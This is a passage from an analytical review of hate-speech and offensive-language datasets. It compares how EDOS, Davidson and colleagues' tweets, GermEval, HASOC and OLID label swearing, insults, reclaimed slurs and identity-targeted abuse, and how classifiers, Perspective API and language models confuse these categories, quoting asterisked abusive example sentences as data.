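| Derogation: aggressive and emotive attacks, including gendered slurs | "I hate women" | 20% |
| Animosity: casual use of gendered slurs, profanities and insults | "Stop being such a little bitch" | 19% |
| Not sexist | "This woman is just stupid." | None |

EDOS thus counts casual "b*tch" as sexist but labels it separately from attacks on women. Anyone who prefers Nunberg's view can remove the casual type, which makes up about a fifth of the sexist comments. That share doesn't indicate how common casual use is elsewhere, because Kirk and colleagues chose some of the comments for containing words such as "b*tch".

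Kirk and colleagues decided not to build their scheme's main categories around the speaker's motives, since motives are hard to judge from a short text. But annotators must still judge intent for the casual type, which covers insults that are "not to intentionally attack women". The type also fits poorly with the definition of sexism as abuse directed towards women, particularly when the person told to stop being a little b*tch is a man. The best justification for including it is probably that the word demeans women indirectly, which is why it belongs under animosity, the category for implicit and subtle sexism.

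Classifiers performed much worse at telling kinds of sexism apart than at detecting it. The best macro-averaged F1 was 0.87 for detecting sexism, 0.73 for sorting it into four categories and 0.56 for sorting it into 11 types. The ten best systems commonly confused aggressive attacks with casual use, two types that share the same gendered slurs. Some of the errors across the 11 types may come from having few examples of the rarer ones, but aggressive attacks and casual use were among the largest types.

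All ten systems misclassified the same 162 of the 4,000 test comments. Of these, 62% were sexist comments that the systems had passed as harmless, and the rest were non-sexist comments that they had flagged. Kirk and colleagues examined 100 of the shared errors and found that the systems had missed rarer gendered insults such as "hag" and "witch", and had flagged criticism of individual women's actions. They attributed 24 of the 100 errors to the annotators, who had, for example, labelled "This woman is just stupid" as sexist, although it attacks one woman without giving her gender as the reason.

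In EDOS, a comment labelled "not sexist" may still attack another group. Annotators could mark such abuse, and a majority did so for 2,098 of the 15,146 non-sexist comments. Researchers still use EDOS to test new methods. *When in Doubt, Consult* (2025), for example, uses it alongside a newer dataset of sexism in English and Spanish.

### African American English

Labellers can also mistake a way of speaking for an insult. African American English has its own grammar and vocabulary, and some of its speakers use reclaimed forms of the n-word in ordinary conversation. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied whether this affected widely used datasets, including Davidson and colleagues'. They used a program to estimate each tweet's dialect, and found that tweets in African American English were more likely to carry a label such as "offensive".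 Classifiers trained on the datasets reproduced this pattern, and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English or its writer identified as African American.

Sap and colleagues then ran a labelling experiment. Some labellers saw only the tweet, while others were also told its likely dialect or its author's likely race. Those who were told that a tweet was probably in African American English were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The wording was the same, so the labels must have depended partly on who the labellers imagined was speaking. A labeller who sees only the tweet therefore lacks information that affects the label, though the experiment doesn't establish which labels were correct.

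The newer evidence is more about particular words than dialect as a whole. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) found a large mismatch for the n-word, described below, and cited 2024 research in which hate speech models disproportionately flagged LGBTQ+ people's reclaimed slurs. Neither result repeats the comparison between dialects, so they don't show whether the gap Sap and colleagues measured has narrowed. They do suggest that models still treat members of a group as if they were its attackers.

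### What members of the group think

One proposed remedy is to have members of the targeted group do the labelling. Chance and colleagues tested the underlying assumption that members will broadly agree. They studied three words: the n-word, "b*tch" and the homophobic slur "f*g", which they call the f-word. From about 12,000 posts on X and some existing datasets, they selected 100 texts per word that an automatic tool had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic.

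Chance and colleagues recruited annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning, three networks for people in the field. Each annotator belonged to a community that had reclaimed the word. Of the 54 people who responded, 21 finished the task, and they interviewed seven of those 21. The annotators had no training and no detailed rule for what counts as hate speech. For each use of the word, they said whether it was derogatory, whom it was aimed at, what its context was, and whether it was reclaimed, either to express pride or as camaraderie among members. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the text as hate speech, once assuming the author belonged to the group and once assuming the author didn't.

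The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. The last two rows compare the annotators with Perspective API, which automatically scores comments for toxicity and, here, for "identity attack". The gap is the average difference between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who would report the text. If three of six annotators would report a post (0.50) and Perspective scores it 0.80, the difference for that post is 0.30.

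| | F*g | B*tch | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Agreement: is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Agreement: what kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Agreement: report it if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Agreement: report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Gap from Perspective, author a member | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
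| Gap from Perspective, author an outsider | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Agreement was low on every question. All the annotators for a word agreed on the kind of reclamation in only 3% to 7% of texts, and their shared answer was nearly always that it was neither kind. Some disagreements came from differences in background knowledge. One annotator connected a tweet saying that "b*tches want a lemonade moment" with Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

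Interviewees gave other reasons. A trans interviewee didn't reclaim "f*g" because they saw it as belonging more to gay men who aren't trans. Both people interviewed about the n-word thought only members of the group should use it, and one said the "-er" form signals malice more strongly than the "-a" form. The two people interviewed about "b*tch" both grew up hearing it used against women and met the reclaimed use later, through college, social media and other communities.

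Chance and colleagues conclude that disagreement is an essential feature of how communities understand reclaimed slurs. That is plausible, but the disagreement they found could also be due to their method. Röttger and colleagues found similarly low agreement when they asked for personal judgements, and much higher agreement when they gave detailed guidelines, which Chance and colleagues did not try. Chance and colleagues also had no outsiders label the same texts, so community members may still be more reliable than outsiders, even if they often disagree. A chance-corrected measure can also be low when almost everyone gives the same answer, which might help to explain the negative figure for the n-word.

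The numbers are little evidence about Black, LGBTQ+ or female users in general, as Chance and colleagues acknowledge, because there were so few annotators and most shared an interest in AI. But the disagreement among them is reasonable evidence that a handful of members can't speak for a whole community.

### How Perspective compared with the annotators

Perspective's scores were closer to the annotators' judgements when the annotators assumed that the author was outside the targeted group (an overall gap of 0.22) than when they assumed the author was a member (0.30). Almost all of this difference comes from the n-word. Perspective scored every text containing it at 0.40 or higher, even though annotators often saw no reason to report the text if a Black person had written it. For "b*tch" the pattern was slightly reversed, and for "f*g" the assumption hardly mattered.

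Although the gaps for "f*g" are similar, Perspective made large errors in both directions. It scored "Smoking 20 f*gs at once is insanity", where the word is British slang for cigarettes, 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report it. It also underrated some plain insults. Its score for "Shut up F*g bag" was 0.90 lower than the share who would report it if an outsider had written it. For "Why are you all being f*gs about it?", addressed to people discussing a politician, the score was 0.79 lower. This comment uses the slur in nearly the same way as the gamer did, and at least 79% of the annotators wanted it reported as hate speech.

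The result was similar for "B*tch, you haven't played sports a day in your life", with a difference of 0.73. So most of the women who judged this sentence did not regard it as an ordinary personal insult when it came from an outsider, regardless of what Nunberg's test implies.

These examples are among the largest mismatches, so they aren't typical. The comparison also treats Perspective's score as the probability that an annotator would want a text reported. Perspective wasn't built to predict quite that, so some of the gap may come from this difference. Perspective was the only classifier in the comparison, so the results don't show how newer systems, such as language models that follow a written definition, would perform.

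### What a classifier can decide when it doesn't know the speaker

Sometimes the speaker's identity makes little difference. Chance and colleagues' annotators tended to treat derogatory texts alike whoever had written them, though the sample was too small for this to be statistically significant. A classifier can reasonably flag a post that wishes harm on gay people and uses a slur for them, even without information about the author's sexuality. It can also learn to recognise "I'm a big black b*tch and I love it!" as self-description, although Perspective's score for this post was 0.55 higher than the share of annotators who would report it if the author was a member of the group.

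More training examples written by members of the targeted group should help with such cases, at least where the wording distinguishes reclaimed uses from hostile ones. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) warns that models trained mainly on outsiders' use of slurs may treat the words as hostile everywhere, including in reclaimed uses.

Other posts are acceptable from a member of the group and abusive from an outsider, but the text doesn't show which one wrote them. Suppose members write 70% of the posts with a certain wording, and the rule forbids only the 30% written by outsiders. A classifier that flags all of these posts has a precision of 0.30, and one that flags none has a recall of zero. A bigger model can't do better from the text alone, because the two kinds of post are identical.

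A classifier could try to work out who is speaking. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to predict whether an author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community, then passed what it had learned to a second model that looked for reclaimed slurs. On Italian and Spanish text, this system performed about as well as a strong standard model without the added step. Their assumption that LGBTQ+ people are more likely to reclaim these slurs is sensible, but an average tendency may be weak evidence about a particular post.

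Predicting authors' identities would have a serious drawback even if the predictions were accurate. Chance and colleagues oppose it because it supports surveillance, and a hidden guess about someone's sexuality could do far more damage than a wrongly removed post. A correct guess also wouldn't settle every case, since annotators in their study often disagreed even when told to assume that the author was a member of the group.

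Platforms can use less intrusive evidence, such as the conversation around a post or whether the person addressed objected to it. They can also let users choose what to see, but a single setting to hide the n-word would hide Black users' friendly conversation along with racist abuse. When the evidence is inconclusive, a platform has to decide which error it would rather make. For an ambiguous reclaimed slur, leaving the post up while a person reviews it may be the better default, because if members of the targeted group write most of these posts, automatic removal would mostly punish them.

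## Schemes that give each text one label, and the errors classifiers make on them

The simplest way to teach a classifier to tell swearing from identity-targeted abuse is to collect texts and have people give each one a single label. The labels are usually ranked, so labellers mark a post that contains both hate and swearing as "hate", and use a label for swearing only when nothing worse applies. These datasets provided some of the first counts of how often classifiers mistake swearing for hate, and hate for swearing. The counts depend heavily on how the researchers found the texts and how the labellers understood the labels.

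### Davidson and colleagues' three labels

Davidson and colleagues began with the website Hatebase's list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They searched Twitter for these terms, downloaded the timelines of the 33,458 users they found, and drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets containing a term from the list. At least three workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The researchers gave each tweet the majority label and discarded tweets without a majority, which left 24,802.

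The list was poor at finding hate speech. The majority chose "hate speech" for only 5% of the tweets, "offensive" for 76% and "neither" for 16.6%. Some of the listed terms, such as "bird" and "charlie", rarely have anything to do with hate. The list also limits what a classifier can learn. A tweet such as "Immigrants are thieves, all of them" could have entered the sample only if one of its words was on the list.

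The labellers agreed least about hate. They were unanimous on about 70% of the tweets labelled offensive (53% of the dataset, out of the 76% given that label) and on a similar share of the "neither" tweets, but on only about a quarter of the hateful ones (1.3% of the dataset, out of 5%). This low agreement has little effect on CrowdFlower's overall agreement score of 92%, because so few tweets are in the hate class.

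Davidson and colleagues then trained a logistic regression classifier for each of the three labels, using words, short word sequences, parts of speech, sentiment scores and a few other features. Each tweet received the label with the highest probability. The overall F1 was 0.90, but for hate speech precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61, which gives an F1 of 0.51. The overall figure must be weighted by class size, since a plain average of the three classes couldn't exceed 0.84 with one of them at 0.51. It mostly reflects how well the model recognised offensive tweets.

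Davidson and colleagues present the false alarms as a success, because the model labelled only about 5% of the offensive tweets as hate speech. But there were so many offensive tweets that 5% of them is a large number:

- 76% of 24,802 is about 18,800 offensive tweets, and 5% of those is about 940 false alarms.
- The model also labelled about 2% of the 4,100 "neither" tweets as hate speech, which adds about 80.
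- The released data contain 1,430 hateful tweets, according to *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a comparison of 38 classifiers. The model caught 61% of them, or about 870.

So about 1,020 of the 1,890 tweets that the model flagged as hate speech were not hateful, according to the labels. This gives a precision of 0.46, which is close to the reported 0.44 given that the percentages are rounded. For every hateful tweet it caught, the model flagged roughly one that was merely offensive. If hateful tweets had been rarer, the same error rates would have produced more false flags for each hateful tweet caught.

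The model also misclassified almost 40% of the hateful tweets, mostly as offensive. Some of those it labelled offensive insulted Jewish or trans people but contained none of the terms most strongly associated with the hate class. The hateful tweets it labelled "neither" tended to contain no swearing or slurs. One said that people who aren't Anglo-Saxon Protestants have "no right to be alive in the US" and called them "foreign filth".

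These results are probably too favourable. Davidson and colleagues chose the type of model using cross-validation, which tests a model on tweets kept out of its training. But they then trained the final model on the whole dataset and used it to label the same tweets. Their description suggests that the published error rates come from this last step, which would mean the model was tested on its own training data.

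Some of the human labels were also wrong. The labellers marked "curiosity is a b*tch" as hate speech, perhaps because they took Curiosity for a person. They gave the same label to a tweet asking why nobody was boycotting the "racist" name Redskins. They marked a tweet about white people defending themselves from "the subhuman trash your sort unleashes on us" as "neither", but the model correctly flagged it.

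A more systematic problem is that the labellers tended to call sexist language offensive rather than hateful, although they treated racist and homophobic terms as hateful. A classifier that recognised attacks on women as hate would score lower on this dataset, and one trained on it learns to call them offensive. Some of the 19,190 tweets labelled offensive may therefore be identity-targeted abuse under the definition the labellers received.

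### The same labels on a more balanced sample

Malmasi and Zampieri (2017), in *Detecting Hate Speech in Social Media*, used a different release of Davidson and colleagues' data, distributed through CrowdFlower. It has the same three labels but only 14,509 tweets, and a much larger share of them are hateful: 2,399 are labelled hateful (17%), 4,836 offensive (33%) and 7,274 not offensive (50%). Their best classifier, which used sequences of four characters, labelled 78.0% of the tweets correctly, compared with the 50.1% that would be correct if every tweet were labelled inoffensive.

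For their 2018 paper, Malmasi and Zampieri trained 16 classifiers on different features, then trained another on the outputs of the first 16, which raised accuracy to 79.8%. They used ten-fold cross-validation, in which a model labels each tenth of the data after training on the other nine tenths.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Offensive | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
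| Inoffensive | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The classifier found about 860 of the 2,399 hateful tweets and labelled most of the other 1,540 or so offensive. It also wrongly flagged about 600 tweets as hateful. Compared with Davidson and colleagues' model, it had better precision and much worse recall. The difference in precision is weak evidence of which model is better, because hateful tweets made up three times as large a share of this sample and there were fewer offensive tweets to mislabel as hateful.

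More elaborate combinations of these features were unlikely to help much. Malmasi and Zampieri found that for 91.6% of tweets, at least one of their classifiers gave the right label, while all of them were wrong on the remaining 8.4%.

They read through the errors and found that in many cases the classifier was right and the reference label was wrong. They don't say how many, so the scores can't be corrected. They recommend having more than three people label each tweet and giving the labellers more explicit instructions.

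One error that they consider genuine is "Girls like you need to be 6 feet under", which the labellers called hateful and the classifier called inoffensive. The sentence isn't harmless, but it is debatable whether it is hate. "Girls like you" might refer to the woman's behaviour and not her sex, which would make this a threat to an individual. The scheme has no label for threats, so a labeller who thought "offensive" too mild for a death wish might have chosen "hate" as the only stronger option.

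### Separating swearing from insults: GermEval

With three labels, swearing at nobody and insulting somebody both count as offensive. In 2018, GermEval, a series of competitions in processing German text, gave them separate labels. *Overview of the GermEval 2018 Shared Task*, by Wiegand, Siegel and Ruppenhofer, describes a dataset of 8,541 tweets with four labels. The table summarises the label definitions and shows the results of the entry with the best average score.

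| Label | When it applies | Training tweets | Test tweets | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROFANITY | Profane words, but the tweet "does not want to insult anyone" | 71 | 48 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| INSULT | The tweet "clearly wants to offend someone" | 595 | 381 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| ABUSE | The target is "seen as a representative of a group", or the tweet dehumanises someone | 1,022 | 773 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
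| OTHER | None of these | 3,321 | 2,330 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The first three labels roughly correspond to untargeted swearing, personal insult and identity-targeted abuse, but the third, ABUSE, is broader than that. Its definition doesn't list protected characteristics and covers any social identity that most people supposedly look down on. It also includes dehumanising an individual, so "Dan is a cockroach" would be ABUSE even though it refers to no group. The F1 of 0.53 therefore measures detection of a category somewhat broader than hate.

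Wiegand and colleagues took tweets from the timelines of about 100 users, starting with people who regularly posted offensive content. They avoided using a word list because searches for words such as "Idiot" or "Schmarotzer" (parasite) had returned tweets with few other offensive words. In the timeline tweets, words such as "Merkel" and "Flüchtlinge" (refugees) appeared almost only in offensive tweets. They therefore added other tweets containing these words, so that a classifier couldn't score well by treating any mention of refugees as offensive.

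They also made sure that no user's tweets appeared in both the training and test data. Without this rule, scores would have been about seven points higher, because a classifier could have recognised the writing style of people who often post abuse. This is one reason not to compare GermEval scores directly with higher scores on English datasets.

The labels were only moderately reliable. The three organisers labelled the same 300 tweets, set aside 60 that at least one of them found incomprehensible or unsuitable, and reached a kappa of 0.66 on the other 240. Every other tweet in the dataset had only one annotator, so mistakes could not be corrected by majority vote.

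The result for PROFANITY rests on very few tweets, so a handful of different answers would have changed the score a lot. The winning entry found 12 of the 48 PROFANITY tweets in the test data and wrongly gave the label to 21 others, which isn't surprising with only 71 examples to learn from. The runner-up scored higher on insults (0.44) but lower on profanity (0.20).

Insults were a larger and more informative failure. The winning system missed 264 of 381, although it had 595 to learn from. The published scores don't show whether it labelled the missed insults as abuse or as harmless. Wiegand and colleagues examined the output and found that the best systems mostly caught offensive tweets containing typical offensive words and mostly missed those without any. In one missed tweet, the writer asks how anyone is supposed to take women seriously any more.

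The 2019 competition tested whether more data and newer models would help. *Overview of GermEval Task 2, 2019 Shared Task*, by Struß, Siegel and colleagues, describes the 7,025 tweets added that year. Some came from far-left users and from discussions of antisemitism, because most of the earlier material came from the far right. Agreement among four annotators on a sample was 0.59 (kappa). The best entry used BERT, a language model trained first on large amounts of unlabelled text and then for a particular task. Its F1 scores were 0.51 for abuse, 0.39 for insult and 0.26 for profanity, hardly different from the year before.

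The organisers also retrained one of the leading 2018 systems, which didn't use a neural network, on all the available data. Its average across the four labels was 0.54, the same as the BERT entry's. It did much better on profanity, with an F1 of 0.43, and found 50 of the 111 profane tweets, while the BERT entry found 19. In 2018 the same team's system scored 0.20 on profanity with 71 training examples, and the retrained one had 271. The test sets differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a lack of examples was a large part of the problem with profanity. For insults, about 2.7 times as many examples made little difference.

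### HASOC

A similar scheme appears in HASOC, a series of competitions organised by the Forum for Information Retrieval Evaluation in India. Mandl, Modha and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020*, describe its labels for English, German and Hindi tweets:

- HATE covers negative claims about people as members of a group. The grounds include political opinion and social status, and the example is "all poor people are stupid".
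- OFFN (offensive) covers insulting, degrading, dehumanising or threatening an individual.
- PRFN (profane) covers swearing and obscenity without hate or insult.

"Dan is a cockroach" would be labelled OFFN here, but in GermEval it falls into the same class as attacks on groups. A classifier trained on one dataset and tested on the other would be scored as wrong on such sentences even if it had perfectly learned the labels it was trained on.

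In *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2021*, Mandl, Modha and colleagues (2021) kept almost the same definitions but collected new data. The table compares the English parts of the two competitions.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| PRFN training tweets | 1,377 | 1,196 |
| OFFN training tweets | 321 | 622 |
| HATE training tweets | 158 | 683 |
| Training tweets with none of these | 1,852 | 1,342 |
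| Raw agreement between labellers | 69% | 55% |
| Best macro-averaged F1 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

In 2020 the organisers used a deliberately weak classifier to pick out tweets that might be hateful or offensive, then had students label them. Of the English tweets the students considered problematic, about three quarters were only profane and fewer than one in ten were hateful. If a platform sent everything such a filter caught to its hate speech team, the team would mostly be reviewing profanity.

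The best English scores in 2020 were only slightly above chance. If a program guesses at random, using each label as often as it occurs, its F1 for a label is roughly that label's share of the data. With four labels the shares add up to 1, so the average F1 is about 0.25. The best English entry scored 0.27. On the easier question of whether a tweet was problematic at all, the best score was 0.52, and guessing would give 0.50. The organisers think their new sampling method made the task harder, but a fault in the test labels or the scoring seems at least as likely an explanation. Many of the teams used BERT or similar models, and most of the problematic tweets contained profanity, which is usually easy to detect.

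The best score in 2021, 0.67, is clearly better than guessing, but the labellers had agreed on only 55% of the English tweets before a third person settled the conflicts. Some of the examples chosen to illustrate the labels are also doubtful. PRFN is meant for swearing that insults nobody, yet its examples include a tweet that tells somebody to "f*** off" and one that begins "B*TCH GET OUT OF HERE". A tweet shaming people who support the politician Mamata Banerjee is labelled HATE. This is defensible because political opinion is one of the grounds for that label, but a classifier built on most other definitions of hate speech would not label the tweet as hate.

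*T5 for Hate Speech, Augmented Data and Ensemble* (2022) gives a further reason to doubt the 2021 labels. It tested the T5 language model on the simpler task of separating clean tweets from problematic ones. The model flagged 160 of the tweets labelled clean (a third of them) and missed 60 of those labelled problematic (8%). Among the 160, the researchers found at least ten tweets they considered clearly offensive. That is too few to explain most of the 160, though they mention finding others.

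HASOC's overviews report averages across the labels, not a score for each, so they don't show how often the systems confused HATE with PRFN. A system could average 0.67 by handling swearing well and hate badly, or the reverse.

### What a single label leaves out

The table shows how the six example sentences would probably fare under each scheme.

| Sentence | Davidson and colleagues | GermEval | HASOC |
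|---|---|---|---|
| "F*** this printer, it has jammed again." | Offensive | PROFANITY | PRFN |
| "My wife and I are proud old d*kes." | Offensive or neither | PROFANITY or OTHER | PRFN or none |
| "Dan, you are a useless a***hole." | Offensive | INSULT | OFFN |
| "Dan, you are the stupidest man in this office." | Offensive | INSULT | OFFN |
| "Immigrants are f***ing thieves, all of them." | Hate speech | ABUSE | HATE |
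| "Immigrants are thieves, all of them." | Hate speech | ABUSE | HATE |

The three-label scheme gives the complaint about the printer and both insults to Dan the same label, so it doesn't help a moderator who wants to act on the insults but leave the complaint alone. The four-label schemes separate the complaint from the insults. The reclaimed slur is hard to label in all three schemes because it is neither an attack nor ordinary swearing, and labellers have to decide whether the word alone makes the sentence profane.

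None of the schemes records whether an insult or an attack contains swearing. The two sentences about immigrants get the same label, as they should if the only question is whether they are hateful. But a researcher who wants to know whether a classifier misses more attacks when they contain no swear words would have to search the texts for swearing separately.

For the same reason, the profanity label means that a text contains profanity and nothing worse. Many of the 1,617 GermEval training tweets labelled INSULT or ABUSE may also contain swear words, so the 71 labelled as profanity are not a count of all the tweets that do. To use the label correctly, a classifier has to recognise a swear word and establish that the tweet attacks nobody. The second part is much harder, which may be another reason for the low scores.

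Posts that contain several kinds of offensive language cause a different problem. Suppose someone writes, "F*** this printer. Dan, you're an a***hole, and immigrants are thieves." The correct GermEval label is ABUSE. A classifier that answers INSULT has detected a real insult, but its answer counts as an error in the confusion matrix, just as it would if the post contained no insult. Some of the measured confusion between hate and offence could therefore be answers that are true but incomplete.

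Davidson and colleagues found some evidence of this. They looked at tweets that their labellers had marked as hateful but the model had classified as offensive, with a probability only slightly higher than that for hate speech. They judged that most of these tweets really were hateful. If a tweet scores 0.48 for offensive and 0.45 for hate speech, taking the highest number discards the second score, though a moderator would probably want to see both.

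A ranked scheme with one label per text works for a platform that removes hate, warns people about insults and ignores swearing, because the platform needs to know only the most serious thing in each post. But everyone who uses the labels has to accept the same ranking, and a service for young children may care more about a swear word than a mild insult. The ranking is also a poor measure of harm. Under HASOC's scheme, a threat to kill an individual is labelled OFFN, while "all poor people are stupid" belongs to the class above it.

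### Whether later models confuse hate and offence less

Many later results on Davidson and colleagues' tweets don't measure this confusion. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* combines the hate and offensive tweets into one class called "hateful". *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation* (2025) also merges them, "for simplicity". The original labellers had decided that 93% of the 20,620 tweets in the merged class were not hate speech. A classifier can get an excellent score on this task by flagging every swear word.

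Studies that keep the three labels often report an overall figure that hides how well classifiers recognise hate. *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026) lists earlier results on the dataset, with accuracies between 88.5% and 93.1%. Only 5.8% of the tweets are hateful. A classifier that never used the hate label but labelled every other tweet correctly would be 94.2% accurate, so none of these accuracies shows that a classifier can recognise hate.

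In *A BERT-Based Transfer Learning Approach for Hate Speech Detection*, Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2019) trained BERT on 80% of the tweets, used 10% to monitor training, and tested it on the remaining 2,475, of which 142 were hateful. The overall F1 was 0.92, compared with Davidson and colleagues' 0.90.

| | Davidson and colleagues, logistic regression | Mozafari and colleagues, BERT |
|---|---|---|
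| Overall F1 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Hateful tweets missed | 39% | At least 63% |
| Offensive tweets labelled as hate | About 5% | At most 2.6% |
| Tested on tweets kept out of training | Apparently not | Yes |

BERT labelled 63% of the hateful tweets offensive, so it can have caught at most 53 of the 142. It also made fewer false alarms, getting 2.6% of the offensive tweets wrong, including any it labelled "neither". A model can reduce one error and increase the other simply by using the hate label less often, without getting better at telling the two classes apart. The higher overall F1 is no evidence against this, because offensive tweets outnumber hateful ones by more than thirteen to one. Part of the apparent rise in missed hate probably comes from the fairer test.

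Mozafari and colleagues blame many of the errors on the labels. They think the labellers often called tweets hateful because of a disrespectful word, without considering who was speaking, and that BERT's milder classifications were more accurate. This may well be right for some tweets in African American English. It is much less convincing for one of their own examples, "typical c**n activity", which the labellers called hateful and BERT classified as neither hateful nor offensive. The word "typical" implies that race is to blame for the behaviour, much as in Nunberg's test for slurs.

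The same boundary causes trouble in other datasets. *EkoHate* (2024) presents tweets about Nigerian politics, often in a mixture of languages, with the labels normal, abusive and hateful. One of its models produced this confusion matrix:

| True label | Predicted normal | Predicted abusive | Predicted hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | 173 | 5 | 7 | 185 |
| **Abusive** | 5 | 236 | 38 | 279 |
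| **Hateful** | 8 | 38 | 49 | 95 |

The model labelled only 13 of the 374 abusive or hateful tweets as normal. But three quarters of its errors (76 of 101) were confusions between abusive and hateful. It labelled 38 hateful tweets as abusive and 38 abusive tweets as hateful. Because there were many more abusive tweets, these errors affected 40% of the hateful tweets but only 14% of the abusive ones.

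Classifiers also still confuse swearing with insult. *Retriv at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025), a paper from a competition on labelling Bangla comments, reports frequent confusion between "Abusive" and "Profane". Its system also gave the label "Profane" to a comment that called election officials idiots, when the correct label was "Political Hate".

Recent language models can make the opposite mistake from BERT and label offensive posts as hate. Paschalides and colleagues tested several on HateXplain, a set of Twitter and Gab posts that uses Davidson and colleagues' three labels. The best model not trained on the dataset, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, labelled about 230 of the 548 offensive posts (42%) as hate. Its macro-averaged F1 was 0.60, compared with 0.64 for a logistic regression based on word and character counts and trained on about 15,000 of the dataset's posts.

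GPT-6 Sol understands English far better than a program that counts words, so misreading the posts is unlikely to be why it did worse. The simpler program had the advantage of learning from these particular labellers' decisions. HateXplain's labelling instructions were never published, so Paschalides and colleagues had to give the language models Davidson and colleagues' definition instead. At least some of the 230 posts may be hateful under that definition, even though HateXplain's labellers called them offensive.

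## Schemes that record swearing and target separately

A dataset with one label per text can't record both swearing and an attack on a group in the same text. Researchers have tried to solve this by asking annotators a series of questions about each text, giving each text several scores, or labelling individual swear words instead of whole texts.

### OLID: three questions in order

Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, chose a series of questions. They built the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), which contains 14,100 English tweets. Annotators answered up to three questions about each one:

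1. Is it offensive? Any profanity counts, and so does any insult or threat, even a veiled one.
2. If it is offensive, does it target anyone or anything? Insults and threats do. Swearing aimed at nobody does not.
3. If it has a target, is that an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation or an event?

The complaint about the printer and an attack on immigrants are therefore both labelled offensive at the first question, and only the second question separates them. A classifier trained only on answers to the first question learns to give untargeted swearing and identity-targeted abuse the same label.

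| Label | Training tweets | Test tweets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not offensive | 8,840 | 620 | 9,460 |
| Offensive, untargeted | 524 | 27 | 551 |
| Offensive, targets an individual | 2,407 | 100 | 2,507 |
| Offensive, targets a group | 1,074 | 78 | 1,152 |
| Offensive, targets something else | 395 | 35 | 430 |

Untargeted swearing makes up only 12% of the offensive tweets in Zampieri and colleagues' dataset, although most of the swearing in Holgate and colleagues' sample attacked nobody. How the tweets were collected probably explains much of the difference. Zampieri and colleagues searched for phrases such as "she is" and "you are", which often introduce a remark about somebody, and they took half the dataset from searches for political terms such as "MAGA" and "liberals". They also count a tweet that swears and insults someone as targeted, which further lowers the untargeted share.

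Two annotators gave the same answers at every level for about 60% of tweets, and a third annotator broke the tie on the rest. Zampieri and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.83 for the first question, based on only 21 tweets in a trial.

OLID's group label includes some insults that are not identity-targeted abuse and misses some that are. Its definition of a group includes people who share a political affiliation or any "other common characteristic", so insults to liberals count. Given the search terms, there may be many of these. In one published example of a group insult, the writer asks what is wrong with "these idiots" without saying who they are. "Dan, you are as stupid as every other Pole" would get the individual label, because annotators recorded whom the writer attacked, not why. Zampieri and colleagues say only that many of the group insults correspond to hate speech.

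### How well classifiers answered the three questions

*SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of OffensEval, a competition in which 115 teams submitted classifiers for OLID. The last column shows the score for a program that gives every tweet the most common label.

| Question | Best macro-averaged F1 | Best system | Always the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
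| Offensive or not? | 0.83 | BERT | 0.42 |
| Targeted or untargeted? | 0.76 | Keyword rules | 0.47 |
| Individual, group or other? | 0.66 | BERT | 0.21 |

Keyword rules won on the second question, which is surprising because whether someone is swearing at a person or just swearing seems to depend on context. The team that wrote the rules came 76th on the first question. But the test set contained only 27 untargeted tweets, so a few different answers could have changed the ranking on the second question.

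The models that Zampieri and colleagues built for their original paper show a trade-off between missing untargeted tweets and mislabelling targeted ones. A simple classifier based on single words identified 6 of the 27 untargeted tweets and mislabelled about 3 of the 213 targeted ones as untargeted. A neural network identified 17 of the 27 but mislabelled about 36 targeted tweets. A moderator who used the network's labels to ignore untargeted swearing would have ignored those insults and threats too.

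On the third question, their convolutional neural network found 47 of the 78 tweets that targeted groups. It must have labelled nearly all the other 31 as attacks on individuals, because it rarely assigned the label "something else". It didn't correctly identify any of the 35 tweets in that last category, which mixes unrelated targets and has few training examples.

These scores are also higher than a working system's would be, because the researchers tested the classifiers on the second and third questions using only tweets that annotators had already passed to that stage. A working system has to answer the questions in sequence, so it mislabels a group insult if it makes a mistake at any stage. The convolutional network recognised 63% of offensive tweets, 90% of targeted ones and 60% of those aimed at groups. If these errors were independent, the network would correctly label only about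 a third of group insults (0.63 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.34). The best systems in the competition would presumably do better.

### Jigsaw's overlapping labels

A tree of questions still gives each tweet only one final label, which doesn't show whether an insult contained a swear word. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, released datasets in which a comment can have several labels.

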